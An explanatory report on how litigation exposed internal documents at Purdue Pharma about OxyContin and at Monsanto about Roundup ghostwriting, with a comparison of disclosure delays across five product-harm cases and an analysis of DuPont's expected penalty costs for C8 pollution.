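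In 2001 Purdue dropped the sentence from the label and added the FDA's strongest type of warning. That year Purdue's executives told Congress they had not known of extensive abuse before 2000.

In *Origins of an Epidemic*, New York Times journalist Barry Meier (2018) reported evidence against that account. He had obtained a confidential report by federal prosecutors in Virginia, who had investigated Purdue for four years. They found that the company had received reports of people crushing and snorting the pills and stealing them from pharmacies, and of doctors facing charges for selling prescriptions. From 1997 through 1999, sales representatives used the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes about their visits to doctors and other medical staff.

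That is a tiny share of the notes that hundreds of salespeople wrote, so it is poor evidence of how common abuse was. Purdue could also fairly answer that scattered reports did not mean it knew of a widespread problem. It is harder to explain why the company kept telling doctors that OxyContin was less prone to abuse than other opioids while its salespeople were recording abuse.

Some of the evidence is even older. According to the prosecutors, in May 1996 someone sent an article about MS Contin, Purdue's earlier slow-release painkiller, to Richard Sackler, a member of the family that owned Purdue, and Howard Udell, the company's general counsel. The article described how drug users extracted morphine from the tablets to inject it. This gave Purdue a reason to doubt that slow release would deter abusers, though it did not show that anyone was abusing OxyContin.

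### The early suits and the 2007 plea

Most of the early private suits failed. Many plaintiffs had crushed the pills, taken them without a prescription or used other drugs, and Purdue argued that their own conduct had caused their injuries. Patients who had followed their doctor's instructions still had to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor prescribed. Purdue later paid about $75 million to settle with some 5,000 patients. West Virginia's suit got closer to trial than most, but the state settled in 2004 for $10 million. These settlements did not require Purdue to publish its files, and Kentucky's 2015 settlement left the court file sealed. In *More truth about the opioid industry*, Glantz complains that the lawyers in such cases never forced the public release of the documents they had obtained.

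Prosecutors in Virginia wanted to charge three Purdue executives with felonies. They were Udell, Michael Friedman, who had run marketing before becoming president, and Paul Goldenheim, the chief medical officer. *JUST UNSEALED* (Posner, 2020) reports that a six-page Justice Department memo from October 2006 recommended charges including conspiracy, money laundering and fraud. Purdue's lawyers appealed to the Deputy Attorney General. Former government lawyers said that senior officials then signalled they did not support the indictments, and a former drug enforcement official recalled the lead prosecutor, John Brownlee, saying he had been "outgunned" (Advisory Board, 2018).

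In May 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of OxyContin. It admitted that between late 1995 and mid-2001 some supervisors and employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted the drug as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. The agreed statement of facts also described a company study in which about 68% of the oxycodone in a crushed tablet could be drawn into a syringe. Salespeople had been telling doctors that the oxycodone was hard to extract.

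Purdue and the three executives paid about $634 million in total. The company had taken in about $2.8 billion from OxyContin during the period the plea covered.

A plea ends a criminal case without a trial, so the prosecutors never had to show the documents to a jury or question the executives in public. The negotiated statement of facts blamed unnamed "supervisors and employees". The executives pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour that holds senior managers responsible for a company's violation even if they knew nothing about it. Evidence before a grand jury is secret by law, and the Justice Department does not normally publish the memos in which prosecutors argue for charges. Meier got his copy of the Virginia prosecutors' memo through a leak. The memo ran to more than 100 pages, and the full text has never been made public, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Paul Pelletier on Corporate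 Crime and Corporate Power in America*.

Doctors could learn from news of Purdue's 2007 guilty plea that its salespeople had lied about OxyContin. But the plea did not establish how much the people running the company had known, and they stayed in charge. According to the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion on Purdue's bankruptcy, the Sacklers took less than 15% of the company's revenue each year before the plea and as much as 70% afterwards. By 2016 they had withdrawn about $11 billion.

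Senator Maggie Hassan thinks decisive action in 2006 could have prevented "untold harm", Legal Reader reports. Felony charges against the executives would at least have made it harder for the company to continue as before, though nobody can say how many prescriptions the charges would have prevented.

### The Massachusetts complaint

Massachusetts sued Purdue in June 2018 and named eight members of the Sackler family as defendants. Its lawyers quoted Purdue's internal emails and board papers at length in an amended complaint, but large parts of the public version were blacked out because Purdue had produced many of the documents under a confidentiality order. News organisations asked for the full text, and a state judge ordered its release in January 2019.

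The best-known quotation is Richard Sackler's prediction, at OxyContin's launch party, of "a blizzard of prescriptions that will bury the competition". It is good evidence of how much Purdue hoped to sell, but no evidence that Sackler knew the drug was dangerous.

Oxycodone is stronger than morphine, but many doctors thought it was weaker. In 1997, Friedman wrote to Sackler that it would be "extremely dangerous" at that stage to make doctors think OxyContin was as strong as morphine or stronger. Sackler agreed. Both men knew that doctors were mistaken about the drug's strength and decided not to correct them, because doing so might have reduced sales.

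In February 2001, after a report of 59 OxyContin deaths in one state, Sackler wrote to executives, "This is not too bad. It could have been far worse." The same month he wrote that the company should "hammer on the abusers", whom he called "reckless criminals". The emails show how one of Purdue's owners responded once he knew of the problem. They do not contradict what its executives told Congress, because both were written after the date when Purdue said it had learned of the problem.

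The complaint also covered the years after the 2007 plea. In 2013 the consulting firm McKinsey advised Purdue to "turbocharge" its sales of OxyContin, and the company based a sales programme on that advice.

### The national litigation and the 2020 plea

In December 2017 a panel of judges sent the federal opioid suits to Judge Dan Polster in Ohio. This multidistrict litigation grew to thousands of cases, mostly brought by cities, counties and tribes. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, just before the first trial was due.

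No jury heard a state's case against Purdue. Bankruptcy automatically halts suits against the company that files. The bankruptcy court also halted suits against the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, and repeatedly extended that order (*Notice of Bankruptcy Court Order Confirming Bankruptcy Plan*, 2025).

In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three federal felonies. The first count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the charging document, was conspiracy to defraud the United States and to break the federal drug law. Purdue admitted that after its 2007 plea it had kept marketing opioids to more than 100 health care providers it had good reason to think were supplying the illegal market, while telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme against this. The other two counts concerned kickbacks, including payments to a medical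 records company, Practice Fusion, for software alerts that prompted doctors to consider opioids.

Prosecutors again charged no member of the Sackler family, but this time the plea agreement required Purdue to make a set of its documents public.

### Did the marketing cause the deaths?

Goldenheim's lawyer, Andrew Good, said in 2018 that prosecutors had brought no charge of false testimony or concealment "because none of that happened". If the former government lawyers are right, there were other reasons. But Good also said that he and his colleagues had presented their defence without seeing the prosecutors' memo, and no court has tested what was in it.

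Purdue answered the Massachusetts complaint by saying that its drugs made up less than 2% of opioid prescriptions and that the state was confusing medicines with heroin and illegal fentanyl. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because counting prescriptions gives a few days of weak codeine tablets the same weight as a month of high-dose OxyContin. The second point is stronger. DeStazio, in *Notre Dame researchers find doctors played a critical role*, cites official figures of about 860,000 opioid overdose deaths since 1999. Nearly 318,000 of them, or 37%, involved prescription opioids, which came from many manufacturers.

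The Sacklers say that they acted lawfully and that the FDA approved the label's wording. Kathe Sackler, a former board member, told a House committee in 2020 that she could find nothing she would have done differently, given what she believed at the time.

Purdue's files are strong evidence that the company heard about abuse early and that its salespeople misled doctors. Proving that this killed people also requires showing that doctors prescribed more because of what they were told, and that the extra prescriptions led to deaths that would not otherwise have happened. In 2019 a North Dakota judge dismissed the state's suit partly because Purdue could not control what doctors prescribed or what patients did with the pills.

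The best evidence on these steps comes from a 2022 paper by the economists Abby Alpert, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and David Powell, which compared five states with the rest of the country. When OxyContin went on sale in 1996, those five states made doctors use special triplicate forms to prescribe the strongest opioids. Court documents showed that Purdue saw the forms as a serious obstacle and suggested that it marketed the drug less in those states. In the years after the launch, the five states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as the others. Their overdose death rates had been higher than other states' before 1996 but then grew much more slowly, and the difference lasted for twenty years.

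OxyContin very likely contributed to that. But the comparison measures the combined effect of the drug's arrival and its promotion, so it cannot separate the effect of false claims from the effects of honest advertising or easy access to a strong new opioid. In July 2026 Evans and Lieber reported that doctors had begun prescribing opioids more often and more heavily for chronic pain in the late 1990s, which contributed to the deaths. Purdue can cite this as evidence that doctors made the decisions, but its critics can reply that Purdue had spent those years trying to influence them.

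### The opioid archive

Much of the material for this kind of research comes from the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, a free online collection that UCSF runs with Johns Hopkins University. The archive opened in March 2021. According to Tasker, it held more than six million documents by the end of 2025, up from just over four million a year earlier.

Most of the archive's large collections came from settlements and bankruptcies. McKinsey's $573 million settlement with the states supplied more than 114,000 documents. India Education Diary's *UCSF* says they show how the firm helped opioid makers increase sales. The archive also has files from the drug makers Insys and Mallinckrodt, and expects about 1.9 million documents from Teva and Allergan. The UCSF Industry Documents Library began adding another 3.8 million from Endo in July 2025, according to its *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs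 Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025).

Purdue's files would be far larger than all of these. The company and the Sacklers had reportedly resisted releasing the full set, according to The Week's *Purdue Pharma will release millions of previously hidden documents*. But in 2021 the company needed support for a bankruptcy plan that many states opposed. *Mediator's Report* (Chapman, 2021) records that fifteen of them accepted a deal after two months of talks. The deal added only $50 million in new cash to a settlement of about $4.5 billion, but it greatly expanded what Purdue had to publish.

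The Supreme Court threw out that plan in June 2024 because it protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. A new $7.4 billion settlement kept the provision for a public archive. The bankruptcy court confirmed the new plan on November 18, 2025.

In the final plan, Purdue Pharma (2025) agreed to hand over every document it had produced in earlier investigations and lawsuits, more than 13 million, along with the depositions and privilege logs. It also promised an estimated 20 million documents that it had collected but never produced. These come from the files of more than two hundred people, including every Sackler who worked at Purdue or sat on its board, and from an email archive going back to the 1990s.

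Purdue also gave up privilege over hundreds of thousands of documents. Most date from before May 2014 and contain legal advice on subjects such as marketing, submissions to the FDA and payments to the Sacklers. By contrast, Minnesota had to fight the tobacco companies up to the Supreme Court for about 39,000 privileged documents. Those companies planned to stay in business and expected more lawsuits, whereas Purdue was passing its business to a successor and needed the states' approval.

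A trust will withhold the privileged papers until six years after the plan takes effect or until six months have passed with no major related litigation pending, whichever comes first. Privileged documents on other subjects will stay closed permanently. Papers covered by another company's privilege will also stay closed unless that company's claim is resolved.

The plan took effect on May 1, 2026 (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *Purdue/Sackler $7.4 Billion Opioid Settlement Goes into Effect*, 2026), so the privileged papers could remain closed until May 2032. Within days, groups representing the people and governments with claims against Purdue had named their members of the board that will oversee publication (Sullivan, *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named*, 2026). The board has fourteen members, and the plan bars Purdue's current and former directors, officers, employees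 and lawyers from joining. Its $39 million budget is a little over a dollar for each of the 33 million unprivileged documents, and only $2 million was due at the start.

A law firm must check the unprivileged documents for protected information, such as patients' medical details, before the board gets them. The plan calls for "best efforts" to finish this review by May 2027. Massachusetts officials expected the documents to go into the existing opioid archive, which would make it more than six times its 2025 size.

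## What did the Roundup lawsuits reveal about Monsanto?

Monsanto developed the weedkiller Roundup in the 1970s. Its active ingredient, glyphosate, became the most widely used herbicide in the United States. Since 2015, tens of thousands of people have sued, alleging that Roundup gave them non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and inherited the suits.

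Purdue's files took decades to come out, but many of Monsanto's became public in 2017, before any jury had heard a Roundup case. The Monsanto files reveal a good deal about how the company influenced scientific articles and regulators, but much less about whether glyphosate causes cancer, which experts still dispute.

### The disagreement over glyphosate

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. It found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and strong evidence of DNA damage in human cells.

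Most regulators disagree with IARC. The EPA concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was "not likely" to cause cancer, and European, Canadian and Japanese authorities have reached similar conclusions. Dose explains only part of the split. IARC's ratings, like the one it gave PFOA, leave out dose, while regulators generally consider the doses people encounter. But the European Chemicals Agency also leaves dose out of its classifications, and it still does not classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. Another difference is the evidence each side used. IARC relied on public research, while regulators also had manufacturers' unpublished studies.

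### How the Monsanto Papers became public

In October 2016 the US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation sent the first 19 federal suits to Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco, according to its *Conditional Transfer Order (CTO-10)* (2017). He decided that before any individual case went ahead, the plaintiffs had to show enough admissible evidence that glyphosate or Roundup could cause this cancer in anyone. Monsanto handed over millions of pages and marked a high percentage of the documents confidential.

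When the plaintiffs' lawyers attached some of these documents to their motions, Monsanto asked the court to seal them. In *Pretrial Order No. 15*, issued on March 13, 2017, Chhabria (2017) refused most of those requests. He reasoned that because Monsanto was relying on the EPA's reports, it needed compelling reasons to seal documents about them, and embarrassment was not enough. He also saw no trade secret in how the company had tried to influence agencies. The New York Times reported on the documents the next day.

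Documents that nobody had filed with the court were harder to release. Monsanto's lawyers, Hollingsworth LLP (2017), argued in a February letter that the protective order existed to speed up the case, not to give the media papers that might never reach the court. Chhabria largely agreed, and let the plaintiffs challenge a confidentiality marking only if they explained why the document was likely to be relevant.

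Brent Wisner, a lawyer at the Los Angeles firm Baum Hedlund, then prepared explanations for 86 documents and notified Monsanto on June 30. Under the protective order, the company had 30 days to ask the court to keep them confidential, or the protection would lapse. Monsanto told Wisner that none of the documents was relevant and that it would not release them, but it never filed the request. On August 1, Baum Hedlund published all 86. It also sent them to the EPA's inspector general, a California agency and members of the European Parliament.

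Monsanto accused the firm of violating the confidentiality order. It asked for a fine and for the documents to be taken down, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Monsanto Marshals Scientists in Herbicide Suit*. Chhabria was annoyed with both sides at a hearing on August 24, recorded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2017). He called Monsanto's position on relevance "almost laughable" and said he would no doubt have ordered the release if Wisner had asked. But Wisner knew the two sides still disagreed about the procedure, and the judge told him he had behaved like a "PR man" instead of a lawyer. Chhabria was inclined to remove the firm from the committee leading the plaintiffs' side. If Chhabria meant what he said about the documents, Monsanto's missed deadline mainly let the public see them sooner.

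### What the documents show

Seven of the studies in Dong and Gagnon's review concern glyphosate. One of them, by Krimsky and Gillam (2018), in *Roundup litigation discovery documents*, covers the main findings. (Carey Gillam worked for U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that publishes the documents.)

The best-known email dates from February 2015, when Monsanto expected IARC to classify glyphosate as a possible or probable carcinogen. In it, Monsanto scientist William Heydens discussed a paper to counter that finding and suggested that the company could save money by doing the writing itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded his colleagues that they had handled a 2000 paper by Williams, Kroes and Munro the same way.

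Monsanto hired a consultancy, Intertek, to organise a review by outside experts. When the journal Critical Reviews in Toxicology published it in September 2016, the authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. But Heydens had sent Intertek his edits to a draft that January, and in February he had told the firm what he thought should stay and what could go. This is stronger evidence than his proposal from the year before, because the emails contradict a published statement. The journal issued a correction in 2018.

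Another frequently cited example is weaker. In August 2015 David Saltmiras, a Monsanto toxicologist, listed among his activities that he "ghost wrote" a cancer review by Helmut Greim and others. But Saltmiras was one of its four named authors, so readers could see that Monsanto had taken part. The open question is how much the other three contributed. (The Vioxx documents had raised similar doubts about authorship.)

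#### Contacts with regulators

In February 2015 the federal Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry announced that it would publish its own review of glyphosate by October. Monsanto asked EPA officials to help persuade the agency to drop or delay the review, arguing that it duplicated the EPA's work. That June a Monsanto scientist, Eric Sachs, texted a former EPA toxicologist that the company was trying to avoid "a domestic IARC". By October the review was on hold.

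Krimsky and Gillam conclude that Monsanto's real worry was what the review would find, and the text message supports that conclusion. But the message doesn't show why the EPA officials helped. They may have been doing Monsanto a favour, or they may simply have thought it wasteful for two agencies to review the same chemical at the same time.

#### What Monsanto had tested

Besides glyphosate, Roundup contains other ingredients, including surfactants that help the glyphosate stick to leaves and penetrate them. In a 2003 email, the Monsanto toxicologist Donna Farmer warned a colleague not to say that Roundup was not a carcinogen, because the company had not done the necessary tests on the complete product. It had tested glyphosate alone far more extensively.

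Farmer was not saying that Roundup caused cancer. A careful scientist would give the same warning about any product that had not gone through those tests. But the difference between Roundup and its active ingredient mattered to customers, who were spraying the complete product.

### The 2000 review and its retraction

The paper Heydens mentioned appeared in April 2000 in Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology. Its named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of them Monsanto employees. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people under present and expected conditions of use.

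Heydens was recalling the paper fifteen years later, so his email alone would not settle who wrote it, but emails from closer to the time are better evidence. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes describe emails in which Monsanto employees praised one another for their contributions, including the writing. One employee hoped the paper would become "'the' reference" on Roundup's safety.

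Kaurov and Oreskes found that the paper was among the most cited 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate. The EPA cited it in its 2016 assessment, and government bodies including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to cite it without caveat after the emails came out. Some Wikipedia editors tried to note the paper's origins, but others removed the notes, and editors defended the paper partly by arguing that no journal had retracted it.

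New York Medical College, where Williams worked, reported in 2017 that it had found no evidence he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. The journal did nothing until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to it on July 25, 2025. Co-editor-in-chief Martin van den Berg said theirs was the first complaint to reach him, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). He retracted the paper that November.

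The public therefore learned about the email almost 17 years after the paper appeared. The correction took another eight years and eight months, of which the journal needed only the last four months. The court documents were online that whole time, but publishing them did not oblige anyone to check the literature. Van den Berg acknowledged that he could have retracted the paper in 2017.

Monsanto had been much quicker to get an unfavourable paper retracted. In 2012 another journal published a rat study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues that reported harm from Roundup. Monsanto organised letters calling for its retraction and tried to hide its own role, and the journal retracted the study the following year. The journal's editor had signed a consulting agreement with Monsanto in 2012 and did not disclose it. Many academic scientists also thought the study was poor, so the retraction may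 have been justified, but for years nobody organised a similar campaign against the 2000 review.

#### Was the retraction justified?

Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees appeared to have helped write the paper without being named as authors. He also objected that its conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies even though other studies existed, and that the authors might have received undisclosed payments from the company.

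Bayer replied that the acknowledgements properly recorded Monsanto's involvement. They thank its scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for scientific support, but do not disclose that Monsanto employees drafted the text.

In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), a group of 66 researchers led by Borgert and Abdollahi called the decision censorship. They argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error, and that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, as the original paper had disclosed. Later reviewers who had those studies reached similar conclusions. These are good answers to the complaint about missing studies, but not to the one about authorship. People find such a review persuasive largely because they trust its authors to have judged the evidence independently.

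Their evidence also includes the Greim review and the 2016 expert panels, and Greim himself signed the editorial. In June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating the Greim review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland denies that Monsanto ghostwrote his paper, and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd". Heydens's email is poor evidence against Kirkland, since Heydens only suggested adding Kirkland's name to a future article.

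### Does glyphosate cause cancer?

Monsanto's influence on the literature does not prove that its product is dangerous. A company might secretly write a review because it fears the truth about its product, or because it believes the product is safe and wants a more persuasive author to say so.

Monsanto's lawyer, Joe Hollingsworth, made a version of this argument at the 2017 hearing. He said the company had used the word "ghostwriting" loosely, and that the emails concerned literature reviews, not the original animal and human studies that experts had to assess. Chhabria thought the reviews were relevant because Monsanto had presented such work as independent. When Hollingsworth said Monsanto had not relied on the disputed reviews in its court filings, Wisner brought up the Greim paper, and Chhabria seemed to remember seeing it cited several times in those filings.

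Both men were partly right. The emails are a reason to give less weight to reviews that Monsanto helped write, but they do not change the data on tumours in rats or illness in farmers. Scientists have to go back to the studies that produced those data to decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that ghostwriting of the 2000 review would not have changed its assessment, and Bayer points out that regulators worldwide still consider glyphosate safe when people use it as directed. The EPA's finding is not final, however, because a federal appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider it. The agency has said that its new assessment will not rely on the retracted paper (The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025)).

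Courts have not settled the scientific question either. Chhabria let the federal cases proceed in 2018 but considered the evidence a close call. Juries found for the plaintiffs in the first three Roundup trials, in 2018 and 2019. The law firm Wisner Baum celebrated the third verdict in *Monsanto Hit with Historic $2 Billion Verdict Losing Third Straight Roundup Trial*, but a judge later cut the award to about $87 million. Monsanto won many of the later trials. The juries had to decide whether Roundup had more likely than not contributed to one person's illness, and they heard about the company's conduct as well as the science.

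### The settlement and the Durnell ruling

By February 2026 Bayer faced about 65,000 Roundup suits. On February 17 it proposed a $7.25 billion class settlement, according to WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026). It was also asking the Supreme Court to block many of the claims.

John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. Monsanto argued that federal law preempted his claim, meaning it overrode the state law he was suing under. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, so in Monsanto's view a verdict punishing the company for leaving one out would amount to an extra state requirement.

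On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that federal pesticide law overrides state claims that Roundup should have carried a cancer warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The ruling covers claims that a label lacked a health warning the EPA had judged unnecessary (*Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling*, 2026), so it does not block every suit over a pesticide. But the law firm Dechert reads the opinion as extending the same reasoning to other products with similar federal laws, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods.

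#### What preemption does to discovery

A defendant can raise preemption in a motion to dismiss, before it has produced any documents. If the Court had decided *Durnell* in 2015, a judge could have dismissed the early failure-to-warn claims by comparing the complaint with the approved label, regardless of what Monsanto's scientists had written to each other.

People could still have sued on other grounds, such as defective design, but they could only have requested documents relevant to those claims. Monsanto's tests of the complete product would clearly have been relevant. Plaintiffs would have had a harder time justifying a search for emails about who had drafted a journal article, because whether a product is badly designed doesn't depend on what its maker told scientists.

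*Durnell* also gives more weight to the EPA's judgement. Outsiders learned only through lawsuits that Monsanto had helped write papers the EPA cited in 2016. Borgert and colleagues say that modern regulators rely on the underlying studies, not on such reviews. If they are right, the ghostwriting may have made little difference to the EPA's conclusion.

Freedom of information requests can uncover some of the same records as discovery. Gillam used them to obtain thousands of pages from the EPA, including correspondence with Monsanto. But these requests cover only records that public bodies hold, and Heydens was writing to his own colleagues when he suggested that outside scientists sign Monsanto's work.

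## How long does exposure through lawsuits take?

The exposure lag is the number of years between the first internal document showing that a company knew of a hazard and that document's publication. In the five cases so far, it ranges from about five years for Vioxx to about 45 for tobacco. These figures depend a good deal on the choice of starting document.

### Five lags

Except for glyphosate, each count in the table starts at the earliest known paper in which someone at the company recorded evidence that its product could harm people. The count ends when outsiders could first read the paper or a detailed account of it. The third column names the first legal proceeding in which someone is known to have obtained the paper, though an earlier plaintiff may have had it under a confidentiality order. The last column gives the totals for other reasonable start and end points.

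| Product | First internal document | First proceeding to obtain it | Published | Years | Other totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1953: Teague's survey at R.J. Reynolds | Minnesota's suit, filed 1994 | 1998 | 45 | 31–40 |
| PFAS | 1961: DuPont's report on rat livers | *Tennant*, filed 1999, or the class action after it | early 2000s | about 40 | 20–43 |
| Vioxx | 2000: memo on three heart attacks | Patients' suits, by 2005 | 2005 | 5 | 7–10 |
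| OxyContin | 1997: Purdue sales notes on crushing and snorting | Federal criminal investigation, by 2006 | 2018 | 21 | 10–22 |
| Glyphosate | 2003: Farmer's email on missing tests | Federal Roundup suits, from 2016 | 2017 | 14 | 2–17 |

Teague mostly reviewed published studies, so one could fairly count the tobacco delay from the British scientists' 1958 report instead, which makes it 40 years. Brown & Williamson's 1963 memo on nicotine leaked in 1994, after 31 years.

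The PFAS row is the least certain, since it is hard to tell when the 1961 report became public. The delay is about 20 years if counted from DuPont's 1981 records of birth defects. 3M's 1975 note of the phone call about fluorine in human blood went online with Minnesota's exhibits in 2018, 43 years later. Some of 3M's research reached scientists much sooner. In a 1978 study, 3M gave PFOA to monkeys for 90 days, and every animal on the highest dose died. Grandjean notes that a 1980 review article summarised some of the findings, and that a 1992 doctoral thesis remarked that nobody had reported a follow-up.

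The figure for Vioxx depends on the starting point. Counting from Merck's internal analysis of deaths in April 2001 gives seven years, since outside researchers described it in 2008. *Reporting bias in medical research* criticises the company for not disclosing that analysis promptly. Counting from the 1996–97 study of prostacyclin gives about ten years. The OxyContin total falls to ten years if the agreed facts in Purdue's 2007 guilty plea count as publication.

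Glyphosate hardly fits the definition, because no published Monsanto document shows that the company believed it caused cancer. The emails about drafting the 2000 review became public 17 years after the review, and Heydens's 2015 email became public after two years. The delay for Monsanto's campaign against the Séralini rat study, published in 2012, falls in between. Critics accused the company of trying to discredit the study, but *Strategic science translation in emerging science* says they could not prove it until internal emails came out in 2017.

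These lags measure how long the companies kept documents private, but the public sometimes received a warning much earlier. The Surgeon General told Americans in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, 34 years before Teague's survey came out. A product can also harm many people during a short lag. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate that Vioxx may have caused up to 120,000 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal, in about five years on sale.

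### Where the time went

The next table splits each lag into four stages. The figures are rough, and the longest stage is in bold.

| Product | Knowledge to visible harm | Harm to first suit | First suit to production | Production to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0 | 1 | **42** | 2 |
| PFAS | **34** | 4 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Vioxx | **4** | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| OxyContin | 3 | 1 | 5 | **12** |
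| Glyphosate | **12** | under 1 | 1–2 | under 1 |

"Visible harm" here means that outsiders had good reason to suspect the product. That reason was the research of the early 1950s for cigarettes, the death of the Tennant family's cattle in the mid-1990s for PFAS, and IARC's 2015 rating for glyphosate. The IARC rating gave people a reason to sue but did not settle whether glyphosate had harmed anyone.

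The date when Vioxx's harm became visible is debatable. The table uses 2004, when the placebo trial led Merck to withdraw the drug, but Merck had sent the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000. If those results count as visible harm, most of the four years fell between the harm and the main wave of suits.

Slow diseases explain only some of these long lags. An overdose can kill within hours, yet the OxyContin lag was four times as long as the Vioxx lag. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, but researchers had already linked it to cigarettes by 1953, so waiting for the disease to appear explains none of the 45-year lag.

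Latency probably mattered most for PFAS, where people were also unaware that they were swallowing the chemical. The law professor Roy Shapira and the economist Luigi Zingales point out that about 85,000 chemicals are on the market, far more than regulators can watch closely. When the Tennants complained about their cattle, local regulators told them they were not looking after the animals properly, according to Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*

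Most of the delay in exposing the tobacco research came from failed lawsuits. Those suits failed partly because the plaintiffs lacked the documents, so each defeat made the next more likely. The early OxyContin suits and the 2007 plea left most of the evidence out of public view. Nothing similar delayed the Vioxx or glyphosate documents. There had been no decades of failed suits over C8 either, because DuPont's neighbours had not known they had a reason to sue.

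### What a late penalty is worth

Delay can make a hazard profitable even for a company that expects a large penalty. Suppose a company can stop a leak today for $20 million. If it does nothing, there is a 10% chance that it will pay $1 billion in 30 years. The expected cost in today's money is

probability × penalty ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years.

At 7% interest, $1 billion in 30 years is worth about $131 million today, and 10% of that is $13 million, so leaving the leak is cheaper than fixing it. If the penalty came after ten years, its expected cost would be about $51 million, and fixing the leak would be cheaper. Moving the penalty from year 30 to year 20 would raise its expected cost about as much as doubling the penalty.

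Shapira and Zingales made this calculation for DuPont, using thousands of internal papers that had come out in lawsuits. They focus on a meeting in May 1984, after the company had found C8 in local drinking water. The heads of its business units considered whether to stop using C8, install an incinerator to cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping, but DuPont carried on and more than doubled production.

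A memo from the meeting put the incinerator at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales convert this to $18.8 million in 1984 money. (The figure seems to assume that DuPont would run the incinerator forever. Stopping in 2013, when the company gave up C8, would lower it to about $15 million.) Their deliberately low estimate of the health costs to 70,000 neighbours is $369 million, nearly twenty times as much, so for society the incinerator was well worth the money.

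For shareholders, the relevant cost was the penalty. DuPont paid a $200,000 fine in 1997, about $470 million in settlements and related costs around 2005, and $670 million in 2017. Discounted at 9.8%, the rate on US Treasury bills in 1984, these payments total about $100 million. The incinerator therefore made financial sense only if managers thought the chance of being caught and punished was above 19%.

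The article also says that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984, but that figure is too high. Discounted at 9.8% a year over 33 years, a single payment of $1 billion is worth about $46 million. The $100 million is the value of all the payments together, and about two thirds of it comes from those around 2005. The error weakens the article's own argument, because with a single payment in 2017 the break-even chance would have been about 41%. The article estimates that ten years' less delay would have lowered the break-even chance from 19% to 7.4%.

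#### Did DuPont expect to get away with it?

Nobody knows what chance DuPont's managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont paid so much only after a series of unlikely events. The Tennants found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and whose firm could afford a long fight. DuPont's in-house lawyer wrote candid emails without realising that plaintiffs could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's side used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which made the science panel's work possible. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

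The argument is weakest here because the chance of this exact sequence of events is much smaller than the chance that something would expose DuPont. A whistleblower or 3M's announcement in 2000 that it would stop making the chemical might have done so. Some of the four events also increased the penalty but had little to do with DuPont getting caught.

An amnesty in 1991 is better evidence that chemical companies in the 1980s did not think they had much to fear from keeping quiet. The EPA let companies report risks late without facing full penalties, and they sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

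The 19% figure also leaves out any loss of reputation and stops counting penalties in 2017. Adding the $1.185 billion that DuPont's successors agreed to pay in 2023 lowers the figure to about 14%. Interest rates were also unusually high in 1984. Discounted at 5%, the payments up to 2017 would have been worth about $300 million, three times as much as at the higher rate. Polluting was probably profitable in expectation, but these assumptions make that less certain.

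The calculation also doesn't show why the managers decided as they did. The memo recorded a "consensus" that C8 was not a health hazard at low long-term exposure, but it left out key findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously chose to harm anyone. They also found that the people who made the decisions faced almost no personal consequences. By the time the story came out, those involved in the 1980s had died, retired or kept their reputations, and the news coverage did not mention their role.

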